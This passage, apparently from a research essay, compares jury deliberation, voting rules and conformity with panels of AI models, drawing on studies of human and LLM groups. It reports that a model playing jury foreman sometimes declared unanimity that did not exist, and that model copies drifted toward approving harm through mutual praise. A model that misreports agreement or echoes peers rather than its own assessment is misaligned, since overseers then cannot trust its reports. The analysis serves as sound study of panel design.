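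This is probably because the criminal standard of proof gives the two sides unequal tasks. A juror who wants to acquit needs only one reasonable doubt, while a juror who wants to convict has to answer all of them. Discussion also moved jurors' individual preferences toward leniency. Participants who instead wrote down arguments for both verdicts in private did not shift. That is evidence against the idea that thinking up arguments is enough to cause the shift, but it does not refute the explanation that jurors shift by pooling their arguments, because these participants never heard anyone else's.

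*Explaining Jury Verdicts* (Devine, Olafson and colleagues, 2004) summarises a pattern suggested by laboratory results like these. Juries that begin with at least two-thirds on one side usually adopt that side's verdict, and the rest generally acquit or fail to agree. Sommers's mock juries fit this pattern fairly well, since opinion was divided beforehand and all but one acquitted or failed to agree.

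Several later studies of real juries found no pull toward acquittal, or even a pull toward conviction. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argued that the way those studies coded their data would hide the effect. When they corrected for this in three of the studies, they found a pull toward acquittal, though a weaker one than in mock juries. They suggested it was weaker because the evidence in real trials is usually more one-sided than in experiments, whose designers choose close cases. They were defending their own earlier finding, but the explanation is reasonable.

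The cause of this shift is an instruction, so developers could reproduce it in models more easily than the causes of the other human shifts. A developer could assemble a panel evenly split on a case, give it one standard of proof or the other, and see whether the same shift appears. If it does, a panel that checks content for rule violations could lean toward acquittal or conviction depending on how the prompt words the burden of proof.

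### When small groups reach a moral consensus

Discussion can also pull people back toward the middle. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with the audiences of two live events, 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. Participants rated the acceptability of controversial acts from 0 to 10 and said how confident they were. The acts included an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy and a single, secret sexual encounter between siblings who used contraception. Depending on the case, between 34 and 56 percent of people chose 0 or 10. Participants then formed groups of three and had two minutes to agree on a rating or record that they could not.

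Groups whose members started with similar opinions agreed more often. Among groups with equally wide disagreements, those with one member near the midpoint between the other two were more likely to agree than those with two members close together and one far away. The opposite would happen if groups reached consensus mainly by the majority persuading the dissenter.

Groups were also more likely to agree when the middle member was confident and the members at the extremes were unsure. The middle member's opinion influenced the group's rating the most. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and think they act as mediators. They are not rare, since 29 percent of the people who rated an act exactly 5 put their confidence at 8 or higher.

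The Buenos Aires participants also rated the acts again in private. In groups that had agreed, each extra point in one extreme member's first rating was associated with about a third of a point more in the other extreme member's final rating. There was no such link in groups that had failed to agree. Members who reached a consensus therefore seem to have partly changed their minds, rather than only accepting a compromise.

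Average opinion became more extreme in 41.1 percent of the debates and less extreme in 42.5 percent, with no change in the rest. The moves toward the middle were larger, averaging 1.49 points compared with 1.11. The middle member's influence helps explain both directions. If a group starts at 0, 5 and 10, following the middle member produces a moderate verdict. If it starts at 0, 9 and 10, the average is 6.3 but the middle member is at 9, so following that member makes the group more extreme.

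The researchers did not manipulate participants' confidence, so confident moderates may have had some other quality, such as tact, that made agreement easier. A panel of models may also have no member that can help the group agree in this way. When all the models give nearly the same rating, there are no extreme views to reconcile. When they disagree, the model in the middle may be the most confident, but its stated confidence may have little to do with how good its reasons are.

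### The utilitarian shift in people

Group polarization has no fixed direction, but some moral dilemmas seem to shift groups the same way. Keshmirian's *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021) reports two experiments that she later published with Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami as "Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One" (2022). In each dilemma, someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. In one, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany but keeps quiet, which saves a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs.

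In the first experiment, 73 people in Munich formed 16 groups of four or five. Each person privately rated 16 such decisions from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). Each group then discussed eight of them, for three minutes per decision, and agreed on a rating for each. Afterwards, everyone privately rated all 16 decisions again.

The groups' verdicts were more utilitarian than their members' private ratings, with a coefficient of 0.369. This means the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.45 (e^0.369) times as high for a group verdict as for a private one. If half of the private ratings were above 4, about 59 percent of the group verdicts would be. The second set of private ratings was almost identical to the first, so the shift did not last beyond the joint verdict.

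Keshmirian had considered three ways in which company might affect such judgments:

- **Virtue signalling.** People display firm principles in front of others, so groups should be less utilitarian than individuals.
- **Social deliberation.** Discussion makes people reason more carefully, so groups should be more utilitarian, and the change should last when members are alone again.
- **Stress reduction.** Approving of harm is upsetting and company makes it less so, so groups should be more utilitarian, but only while they are together.

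The results fit only the third. Members may also have gone along with a verdict they did not privately accept, but conformity alone does not explain why the groups became more utilitarian.

The second experiment tested the stress explanation more directly. Seventy people in 15 groups discussed eight of the dilemmas over Zoom and filled in an anxiety questionnaire after each stage. The groups were again more utilitarian. Anxiety fell during the discussion and stayed lower afterwards.

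This supports the stress explanation less than it seems to. Every group discussed every dilemma, so anxiety may have fallen because the dilemmas had become familiar. The stress explanation also implies that if anxiety was still low after the discussion, private ratings should have remained more utilitarian, but Keshmirian concludes that discussion did not change them.

### Consequences, norms and the preference for inaction

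People may approve of a harmful but beneficial act because they care more about the benefit, care less about the rule against the harm, or are more willing to act in general. Keshmirian's dilemmas always set a rule against a benefit, so they could not distinguish between the first two reasons. They provided evidence against the third, because the shift also appeared when the character broke the rule by doing nothing.

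Psychologists can separate all three with the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. It treats a verdict as a series of up to three steps. With probability C, a person chooses whatever has the better consequences. If consequences do not settle the matter, the person follows the moral norm with probability N. If the norm does not settle it either, the person prefers inaction with probability I and otherwise acts. When a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the chance of choosing to act is

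C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If C is 0.2 and both N and I are 0.5, this comes to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40. The table shows how the chance of acting changes in four kinds of case when only one of the three values changes. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Kind of case | Starting values | C rises to 0.36 | N falls to 0.2 | I falls to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, which does more good than harm | 40% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
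| Norm forbids the act, which does more harm than good | 20% | 16% | 32% | 32% |
| Norm requires the act, which does more good than harm | 80% | 84% | 68% | 92% |
| Norm requires the act, which does more harm than good | 60% | 48% | 48% | 72% |

In the first row, the classic dilemma, all three changes have the same effect. But in the second row, where the harm is pointless, someone who cares more about consequences becomes less willing to do it, while someone who cares less about norms becomes more willing.

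In *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025) used this kind of modelling to compare groups with individuals. They found that groups were more sensitive to consequences, but found no difference in sensitivity to norms or in general reluctance to act. This does not prove that there is no difference, but it is reassuring about human groups, since it suggests that they approve of sacrifices because of the benefits and still take norms seriously.

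It also fits poorly with the stress explanation. If being in a group made breaking a norm less upsetting, groups should have shown weaker sensitivity to norms or less reluctance to act. Careful deliberation might produce greater attention to consequences, but then the private ratings in Munich should have moved as well. The cause of the human shift is therefore still unsettled, which makes any comparison with models harder.

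### The utilitarian shift in models

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, repeated the comparison with six models that have since been superseded: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B and QwQ. In the solo condition, one copy of a model argued its view of a dilemma and rated the decision from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. They were told to seek a consensus and gave a rating each time they spoke. Each copy then wrote a private reflection with a final rating.

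The groups were more utilitarian than the solo copies in personal dilemmas, where someone harms a victim directly, for example by pushing one person to save five. The coefficient was 0.594, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. If half of the solo ratings were above 4, about 64 percent of the group ratings would be. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

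The effect did not differ significantly between pairs and triads. It varied much more between models, from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where it was clear only in triads, to 1.65 for Gemma 3. These coefficients are larger than the 0.369 for people in Munich, but the dilemmas and procedures differed, so the comparison is not evidence that models shift more than people do.

Safety training may explain why the shift occurs only in personal dilemmas. Keshmirian and colleagues expected this training to make models especially sensitive to direct, active harm. If it makes a model's first answer unusually strict when the model works alone, discussion can soften that answer more. Comparing versions of a model from before and after safety training would test this.

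Extra reasoning does not seem to be enough to explain the shift. Qwen3 and QwQ are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and both still shifted in groups. But each solo copy answered only once, while the copies in a group kept writing for six rounds. A useful third condition would have a single copy reconsider its own answer six times. If its ratings rose by as much, the cause would be the repeated rewriting rather than the presence of other members.

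### Whether the cause is the same

Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that groups of models resemble human groups only superficially. They argue that human groups become more sensitive to outcomes, while groups of models become either less sensitive to norms or more impartial. This distinction matters because a panel that gives strangers' interests their full weight may be an improvement, whereas one that disregards rules against harm is dangerous. However, the evidence for the distinction is less clear-cut than their conclusion suggests.

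To look for the cause, the researchers gave the models a questionnaire built around the four kinds of case in the CNI model. Pooled across all six models, ratings rose significantly in only one kind, where acting both respects the norm and does the most good, and that rise was only just significant (p = 0.045). The researchers interpreted it as greater sensitivity to consequences, which would make the models resemble people after all. But as the table shows, greater weight on consequences should raise ratings most where a norm forbids a beneficial act, and the pooled ratings did not rise significantly there.

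The models looked less like people when the researchers analysed each one separately. GPT-4.1 became more utilitarian in groups only where breaking a norm had the best consequences. QwQ leaned toward the better outcome whether or not it required breaking a norm. Llama 3.3 shifted most, but it also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst outcomes, so its shift is hard to describe as concern for the greater good.

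The evidence for greater impartiality comes from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures impartial beneficence (giving strangers' welfare as much weight as that of family and friends) separately from instrumental harm (willingness to hurt some people to help others). The researchers state that impartial beneficence rose in groups, but their figures for the individual models are difficult to reconcile with that. The coefficient for impartial beneficence is negative for five of the six models, and the coefficient for instrumental harm is positive for five.

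If a positive coefficient means a higher score in groups, most models became more willing to use people and no more impartial. If it means a lower score, most became more impartial but less willing to use people, which conflicts with their greater approval of direct harm in the personal dilemmas. Weaker sensitivity to norms is therefore the better-supported explanation, at least for some models, although a cleaner analysis could change that.

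A sample discussion in the paper shows how a shift can develop. In the dilemma, a parent must choose which of their two children a wartime doctor will use in fatal experiments, and the doctor will use both if the parent refuses. The first copy gives choosing a child a rating of 2. The second praises this analysis, stresses that the parent is acting under duress, and gives a 3. The first praises the second in return and changes its rating to 4. Soon one of them describes the choice as "moral resilience", and both repeat the phrase in nearly every later turn.

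By the end of the sixth round, both copies are at 6. Neither has argued seriously for refusing to choose, and most of the later turns repeat earlier ones. The shift seems to come from arguments that all favor the same side, combined with the copies' habit of agreeing. Nothing in the conversation suggests relief from stress, but it is only one conversation. The researchers measured features linked to utilitarian judgments in people, such as emotional language and focus on harm, but these features could not explain the models' shift.

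When people in Munich reflected privately, they returned on average to their original ratings. The first copy in the sample discussion instead raised its rating to 7. Its prompt for that reflection contained the whole discussion, so the reflection was private only in that the other copy would not read it. A committee that wants its members' own views might reasonably hold a secret ballot after a discussion, but this could fail with models. It would be safer to record each model's verdict before the discussion, or to put the case to another copy that has not read the transcript.

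Developers can also check for the dangerous version of the shift without knowing its cause. They could give the panel cases in which a norm forbids an act that does more harm than good, and compare its approval of the act before and after discussion. Greater concern for consequences should lower approval. If approval rises, discussion has made the panel more tolerant of harm that outweighs the benefits.

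## Dissenters and the voting rule

Most juries that start out divided still reach a verdict, so the jurors on the losing side must have changed their minds or given in. A unanimity rule requires the majority to win over every dissenter, while a ten-of-twelve rule lets it ignore two. Anyone who builds a panel of AI models also has to choose a voting rule.

### First ballots and final verdicts

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel surveyed American judges about criminal jury trials. Their book, *The American Jury* (1966), covers 3,576 trials. Nagel and Neef report in *Deductive Modeling to Determine an Optimum Jury Size* that 64.2 percent of these trials ended in conviction, 30.3 percent in acquittal and 5.5 percent in a hung jury.

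The book's most influential finding came from juror interviews rather than those questionnaires. Kalven and Zeisel spoke to jurors from a much smaller number of trials in two city courts and worked out how each jury had split on its first ballot. The initial majority usually won, and the minority reversed it in only about one case in ten. *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005) recounts that Kalven and Zeisel compared deliberation to the fluid that develops a photograph, because it brings out a picture already in the negative.

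First ballots cannot support that conclusion, partly because juries often talk before they vote. In 2000 and 2001 the US National Center for State Courts surveyed jurors, judges and lawyers in 382 felony trials in Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington. Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues report in *The Hung Jury* that only about two in ten jurors remembered a vote at the start. Four in ten said the first vote came in the middle of deliberations or later, so it already reflected much discussion.

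Strong majorities also lost occasionally. Of 89 juries that began with a strong majority for conviction, 11 acquitted, and of 71 that began with a strong majority for acquittal, 3 convicted. The initial majority therefore lost in about 9 percent of these juries, close to Kalven and Zeisel's one in ten.

A low reversal rate is weak evidence about the value of discussion. Suppose the initial majority is right in 90 cases out of 100, and discussion reverses ten majorities. If those ten were the mistaken ones, all 100 final verdicts are right. If the reversals are random, discussion typically corrects one error and creates nine, leaving 82 correct verdicts. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities without knowing which verdicts were correct.

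Discussion matters more when the jury starts out evenly split or has more than two options. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans (2009) used the same survey and found that 80 percent of juries with a close first ballot still reached a verdict. Diamond and colleagues describe a mock trial with four possible verdicts, in which 13 of 69 juries did not return the verdict the initial majority preferred. Only four of those 13 were hung. A panel that chooses among several levels of blame may therefore depend more on discussion than a panel that answers yes or no.

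### Hung juries

The later research found hung juries about as often as Kalven and Zeisel had. In the late 1990s, the hung jury rate averaged 6.2 percent in state courts in large urban areas, but it ranged from 0.1 percent in Pierce County, Washington, to 14.8 percent in Los Angeles County. In federal criminal trials, the rate was between 2 and 3 percent.

Most hung juries are more evenly divided than the popular image of eleven jurors against one holdout. In Kalven and Zeisel's sample, 42 percent of hung juries finished with only one or two jurors in the minority. Hans and colleagues found the same split in 19 of 42 hung juries, or 45 percent.

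Juries are more likely to deadlock when the evidence is close. In *The American Jury*, juries hung in 10 percent of the cases that judges rated as close. When judges thought the evidence clearly favoured one side, juries hung in 2 percent of simple cases and 5 percent of complex ones. In the later survey, no jury hung in the cases that jurors rated least ambiguous. Jurors gave those ratings after the trial, so a deadlock may have made the evidence seem more ambiguous, but the judges' ratings show the same pattern. Deadlock was not significantly related to the jury's mix of race, age, education and income.

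A hung jury is a fairly good sign that a case is close, and lawyers can act on it. Diamond and colleagues report that only about a third of criminal cases with hung juries go to a second trial, while half end in a plea agreement or a dismissal. A deadlocked panel of models provides similar information, which a developer would lose by forcing the panel to reach a verdict.

### Jurors who joined a verdict they opposed

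A unanimous verdict can hide disagreement. Waters and Hans compared juries' outcomes with jurors' survey answers about what they would have decided as a "one-person jury". By their most conservative measure, 38 percent of juries included at least one juror who would have decided differently. By another measure, 54 percent did.

On the conservative measure in the paper's table, 351 of 3,497 jurors dissented, or about 10 percent, and most of them gave way. The abstract's statement that over a third of *jurors* disagreed seems to be a mistake.

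| Juror's own verdict | Jury's majority | Dissenters | Held out and hung the jury | Gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquit | Convict | 167 | 59 (35%) | 108 |
| Convict | Acquit | 184 | 23 (12.5%) | 161 |

Dissenters who wanted to acquit were almost three times as likely to hold out as those who wanted to convict. The criminal standard of proof may explain both this and the pull toward acquittal in mock juries. Even so, 108 jurors who would have acquitted if deciding alone went along with a conviction.

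That number is troubling, but it doesn't show that 108 people broke their oath. Waters and Hans point out that some jurors may have reported the view they held before discussion, or the verdict they would have chosen if they were free to ignore the judge's instructions. Dissenters also rated the legally correct outcome as less fair than other jurors did. Some may have accepted that the law required a conviction but thought the law was wrong, in which case their disagreement would be moral rather than about the evidence.

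The jurors who gave way were also less sure of themselves. Only 17 percent kept the same position from the first vote to the last, compared with 43 percent of the holdouts. Both kinds of dissenter were more likely to have sat on juries that voted early and by secret ballot. Early voting may have stopped people from airing their doubts, or juries that were already quarrelling may have voted sooner.

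### What a unanimity rule changes

In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Louisiana and Oregon to convict people of serious crimes without unanimous juries. The justices disagreed about how jurors would behave once they had enough votes for a verdict. Justice Byron White expected the majority to keep listening to dissenters. Justice William Douglas, who dissented from the ruling, feared that further debate would be mere "polite and academic conversation". They had almost no evidence to go on, and both cited *The American Jury*.

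The psychologists Hastie, Penrod and Pennington then tested the question with mock juries that heard the same case but needed twelve, ten or eight of their twelve votes to reach a verdict. Juries that had to be unanimous were more often evidence-driven and discussed the case more thoroughly, while those that could outvote a minority were more often verdict-driven, taking a first ballot in the first ten minutes. The researchers assigned the rules at random, so harder cases can't explain the difference. Non-unanimous juries also deliberated for less time and hung less often.

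Mock jurors might take their task less seriously than real ones, so Diamond and colleagues studied real deliberations. Arizona's Supreme Court let them videotape 50 civil juries between 1998 and 2001. Each jury had eight members, and at least six had to agree on a verdict. Thirty-three juries were unanimous, sixteen outvoted at least one member on some claim, and one hung.

The jurors were aware of the rule. In 37 cases someone mentioned the required number of votes before the jury reached a verdict, 12 of them in the first ten minutes. These early mentions were about twice as common on juries that ended with dissenters (6 of 16) as on unanimous ones (6 of 33). On one jury, the foreperson checked with the bailiff that the lone dissenter had to stay in the room, then told the dissenter "no offense, but we are going to ignore you".

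Some of the dissenters deserved a hearing. In one case, the majority thought a property owner was not liable for an injury because he had not believed the site was dangerous. A dissenter argued that the owner's belief didn't matter if the site really was dangerous. According to Diamond and colleagues, the dissenter had read the judge's instruction correctly, but the majority had the six votes it needed and the discussion ended.

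Diamond and colleagues also asked the judges how they would have decided. In the cases with outvoted jurors, the judge agreed with the majority in eight and with the dissenters in six. When the jury was unanimous, the judge agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Judges can be wrong, but how often they sided with the dissenters suggests that the dissenters' views were reasonable. The dissenters also spoke as much as other jurors and had similar backgrounds.

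All 50 juries in the Arizona study worked under the same rule, so nobody knows how many of the sixteen verdicts would have changed if the rule had required unanimity. Probably few would have, given how often majorities win. The outvoted jurors rated the thoroughness of the discussion at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for the jurors who outvoted them and 6.2 for members of unanimous juries. Resentment could explain the lowest score, but not why jurors in the majority also gave lower ratings than members of unanimous juries.

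A unanimity rule probably helps a dissenting juror least when no other juror agrees. A legal commentary on FindLaw suggests that the rule may simply turn an 11–1 vote into 12–0, whereas at 10–2 the majority may have to listen to the two dissenters. This fits the research on how having an ally helps a dissenter.

Louisiana and Oregon remained the only US states that allowed non-unanimous convictions until *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) ended the practice for serious offences. The Supreme Court relied mainly on history, not on research into juries. Scottish criminal juries have fifteen members, and eight votes were enough to convict until the Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025 raised the requirement to ten. The Act also abolished "not proven", a third verdict that also acquitted. Scottish juries do not hang, because the jury acquits unless the required majority votes guilty.

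A looser rule may also favour one side. Douglas argued that ending deadlocks would mostly help prosecutors. In *The American Jury*, 44 percent of hung juries had one to three jurors holding out against conviction, and 12 percent had one to three holding out against acquittal. A nine-of-twelve rule would have turned nearly four of these deadlocks into convictions for each one it turned into an acquittal. These percentages come from only 48 hung juries, about 21 of the first kind and 6 of the second. The ratio would also hold only if jurors discussed the case in the same way under a different rule, which the mock-jury experiments make doubtful.

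### Strategic voting

Unanimity seems bound to protect innocent defendants, because a wrongful conviction requires twelve people to make the same mistake. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, use a mathematical model to argue that it can have the opposite effect. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Each juror has some private evidence about the defendant, which is more likely to be right than wrong. The jurors vote without talking.
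2. Every juror wants the correct verdict, and prefers to convict only if guilt is sufficiently probable.
3. A single vote to acquit frees the defendant. A juror's vote therefore changes the outcome only when the other eleven have all voted guilty.
4. A juror with doubts should therefore ask what would be true in that situation. Eleven guilty votes would be strong evidence of guilt, perhaps strong enough to outweigh one private doubt, so the juror has reason to vote guilty.

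Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, each juror's evidence is right 80 percent of the time, and jurors want to be at least 90 percent sure of guilt before convicting. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds of the verdict it supports by four. If the other eleven jurors vote on their own evidence and all vote guilty, a juror whose evidence points to innocence has eleven pieces of evidence for guilt and one for innocence. The odds of guilt are then 4¹⁰ to one, or over a million to one.

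But if jurors with doubts vote guilty, a guilty vote becomes weaker evidence of guilt, so each juror has less reason to discount their own doubts. In this example, the two effects balance when jurors whose evidence points to innocence still vote guilty about 58 percent of the time.

| Rule and behaviour of twelve jurors | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
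| Unanimity, everyone votes on their own evidence | Almost none | 7% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 0.69% | 35% |
| Seven of twelve, strategic voting | 0.39% | 98% |

Under the seven-of-twelve rule, jurors have no reason to vote against their own evidence, so strategic jurors vote sincerely. Under unanimity, strategic voting convicts nearly twice as many innocent people as under the seven-of-twelve rule and also frees most of the guilty. A bigger jury can convict more of the innocent, since a unanimous jury of six would convict 0.53 percent of innocent defendants, a smaller share than a unanimous jury of twelve.

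The weakest premise is that jurors don't talk. Peter Coughlan made this objection in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), which adds communication and mistrials to the model. If the jurors in the example honestly share their evidence before voting, they all know how many pieces point each way. With seven for guilt and five against, the odds of guilt are 4², or 16 to 1. That is about 94 percent, above the 90 percent they require, so all twelve vote to convict. With six on each side, they all vote to acquit. Unanimity therefore produces the same results as the seven-of-twelve rule.

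The possibility of a hung jury also weakens the argument. In real trials, a lone dissenter causes a deadlock whether the other eleven want to convict or acquit. A juror's vote can therefore matter even when the others all favor acquittal, so jurors have no reason to assume that everyone else voted guilty. Coughlan identifies conditions under which jurors do best to vote sincerely, and finds that unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

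Honest discussion is easiest when all jurors require the same degree of certainty to convict. A juror who would convict on weaker evidence than the others has a motive to keep quiet about a doubt, because mentioning it might lead the others to acquit. Feddersen seems to have had such problems in mind when he later said that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought" (quoted in Chen 2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*). Mock juries talk for longer under unanimity, but jurors can still leave things out of a long discussion.

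People sometimes vote this way in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports on groups of three or six people given an abstract version of a jury's problem. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. But the theory matched individual votes better than it matched group decisions.

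Jurors who want the right verdict and know the voting rule can vote strategically without being selfish, and a well-meaning model could reason the same way. Unlike courts, developers can easily avoid this by asking each model for its own assessment without mentioning a panel or a voting rule, then applying the rule in software. To test whether a model votes strategically, they could give it the same cases twice, once with a prompt that requires unanimity and once with a prompt that requires a majority, and compare its votes.

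### Twelve models in a jury room

In May 2026 Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, restaged the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit a teenager accused of murder. Twelve copies of one model played the jurors, using either GPT-4o or Llama 4 Scout, both since superseded. Each copy received the evidence and a description of its character. There were three versions:

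- The characters began with the film's votes, 11–1 for guilty.
- They began with the same votes, and the prompt also told them to weigh all the evidence fairly and change position if a counterargument was sound.
- They had no assigned votes.

Ersoz ran each version three times with each model, for a total of 18 runs. Seventeen ended in a hung jury. The other, a Llama jury with no assigned votes, acquitted.

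Because the film is fiction, failing to reproduce its ending matters less than the difference from real juries. All twelve runs that began at 11–1 hung, whereas Hans and colleagues found only two hung juries that had started with a strong majority on either side. In a real jury room, one side usually gives way. Part of the difference comes from Ersoz's rule of ending a run after three consecutive ballots without a change. Some runs stopped after 36 turns, an average of three per juror, when a judge would probably have sent a real jury back to try again.

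GPT-4o juries averaged about one vote change per run in every version. Llama juries averaged 2.0 with the film's votes, 3.3 without assigned votes and 6.0 when told to be open-minded. Ersoz attributes the difference to training with human feedback, on the theory that GPT-4o had more of it and learned to treat abandoning a position as bad behaviour.

Three runs per version and two models are far too little evidence for that. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout differ in many other ways, and Ersoz acknowledges that OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4o's training. The prompts also describe one juror as "absolutely certain the boy is guilty" and the dissenter as "unshakeable", so a model that refuses to budge may simply be following instructions. These descriptions remained even when Ersoz removed the starting votes.

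Other models have conformed readily. In Todorov and colleagues' study of driverless-car dilemmas, for example, debate nearly always ended in unanimity. The studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast doesn't prove that the characters caused the deadlocks. Rerunning Ersoz's case with the same two models and no characters would be an easy way to check.

In Llama juries, the copy playing the foreman also sometimes declared the jury unanimous when it was not, and the text ended with stage directions or "THE END". A panel's software should therefore count the members' recorded votes and never rely on a model's statement that everyone agrees.

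### When to overturn a majority of models

Since the majority is sometimes wrong, a developer might try to identify cases where the panel should side with the minority. This improves accuracy only if the minority is right in more than half of the cases chosen. In June 2026, He et al. tried to identify such cases in their debates between GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The lone model was right in 175 of the 686 two-to-one splits, so always siding with it would have corrected 175 errors and created 511.

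Minority Sentinel is a small statistical classifier trained on records of the debates. It uses 22 features, such as whether the lone model kept its position throughout, whether it introduced new arguments and how much agreement each side's reasoning received. The classifier overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy from 74.3 to about 76 percent. If it had overturned every mistaken majority and no others, accuracy would have been 84.3 percent.

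Asking a stronger model, GPT-4o, to read the debate and decide made the panel less accurate, because it overturned 70 majorities correctly and 94 wrongly. He et al. think GPT-4o shared the debaters' blind spots, which is plausible because models' errors correlate strongly.

The classifier's gain may be smaller in practice. For each of the six question sets, He and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best result on the same questions they then reported. With one cut-off for all six, the gain fell from 1.71 to 1.08 points. Some of the behaviour the classifier measured also came from the prompts, because one model was instructed to resist conformity and another to be relatively open to confident arguments.

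A bigger obstacle to using such a classifier on moral questions is that it learns from questions with known answers, and it did best where answers are easiest to check. On school mathematics, all 11 of its reversals were correct, since a lone model that finds an arithmetic mistake leaves clear signs in the debate. On common-sense questions, only three of five were correct. Three of its nine wrong reversals involved questions with more than one reasonable answer, which is normal in ethics. A developer could train it on human annotators' verdicts instead, but it would then learn to recognise when a lone model agrees with those annotators rather than when it is right.

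A panel can also send split cases to a person. In this experiment, a person would have had to review 686 questions to find 175 mistaken majorities, or about four reviews for each possible correction. That is a lot of work for grading chatbot answers but might be reasonable for decisions about a patient's care.

### What a recorded dissent preserves

Official records can make a group look more united than it was. On the Arizona juries, only the foreperson had to sign a unanimous verdict, but if the jury was split, every juror who agreed had to sign. One foreperson disagreed with the verdict but signed for the whole group because the majority did not need her vote, so the form showed a unanimous jury.

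Appearing unanimous matters because people trust unanimity. Diamond and colleagues cite a survey by MacCoun and Tyler in which members of the public considered unanimous procedures more accurate and fairer than majority ones. A model panel that reports only "the panel finds the conduct unacceptable" may gain the same trust without earning it, whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2.

The size of a split shows how close the case was, but the dissenter's reasons are often more useful. A reader can check whether the dissenter relied on a fact that the majority missed, read a rule differently or gave more weight to some value. More evidence might settle a disagreement about a fact, but a disagreement about values may need a decision from someone with the authority to make it. The reasons should come from the member's own assessment. If the prompt told a model to dissent, its objection may still be a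 good argument, but its disagreement is not evidence about the case.

Software can easily store each model's first verdict, final verdict and reasons. Suppose four of five models find the woman with the kitchen knife guilty, and the fifth disagrees because her partner was standing between her and the only door. If a witness later confirms where he stood, a reader of the full record can see which votes to reconsider. If the record contained only the word "guilty", someone would have to put the whole case to the panel again, and the developers may have retired some of the models by then.

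## Herding and the order in which members speak

A record of first and final verdicts shows that a member changed sides but not why. Suppose eleven jurors say in turn that the woman with the kitchen knife is guilty, and the twelfth, who had leaned toward acquittal, then says the same. The twelfth juror may have decided that eleven people are unlikely to have misread the evidence together, or may still think they are wrong but want to avoid an argument. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard separated these two causes, now usually called informational conformity, which changes what a member thinks, and normative conformity, which changes only what the member says.

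Members can herd, following verdicts already given instead of making their own assessment, either because they fear the other members or because they treat the earlier verdicts as evidence. These two causes need different remedies. A secret ballot protects a juror who is afraid of the others, but it doesn't stop her from treating their votes as evidence if she already knows how they voted.

### From lines to moral dilemmas

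The classic experiments used an easy question. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, placed one participant in a group of actors posing as fellow participants. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The actors spoke first, and on certain trials they all named the same wrong line. Participants followed them about 32 percent of the time, according to figures that Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, take from Asch's first report. The rate fell to about 5.5 percent when one other person in the group gave the right answer.

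The change in numbers can't easily explain such a sharp drop, because six people against two is still a large majority. An ally makes disagreement less embarrassing, but also gives the participant evidence that someone else sees the lines the same way, so the drop does not prove that the pressure was purely normative.

People conform on moral questions too. Kundu and Cummins (2013) asked participants to judge dilemmas either alone or among actors who mostly gave the opposite of the usual verdict. Those among the actors were more critical of acts people normally accept and more tolerant of acts people normally condemn. Paruzel-Czachura and Wojciechowska moved the experiment to Zoom, with 120 participants. They found conformity across their dilemmas as a whole, but on only half of them individually.

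People conform to some moral verdicts more readily than others. When Bostyn and Roets told people how others had answered trolley-style dilemmas, participants moved toward majorities that refused to sacrifice one person to save several, but not toward majorities that approved of the sacrifice. This kind of conformity would make groups less utilitarian, so it cannot explain the utilitarian shift.

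In an online experiment published in 2017, participants made moral judgments without an audience. About 300 Americans judged a family that ate its dead pet dog, and about 300 others judged passengers who sacrificed an injured man to save a sinking lifeboat. The scale ran from 0 (completely acceptable) to 10 (completely condemnable). Some participants first read that 58 earlier respondents had condemned the family (65 for the lifeboat), and others read that the same number had found the act acceptable. The family scored 7.1 among participants who read about condemnation and 5.8 among those who read about acceptance. The lifeboat passengers scored 6.1 and 4.8. Participants who saw no numbers gave scores in between, which did not differ significantly from those of either group.

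Normative pressure was probably weak here, since the participants never met anyone. In a follow-up, calm appeals to principle moved people more than outbursts such as calling the passengers barbaric, which also suggests that the pressure was weak. But if participants were looking for information, they were willing to rely on a count for one side only. Both sides' counts were true, so seeing them together would have shown only that many people had taken each view.

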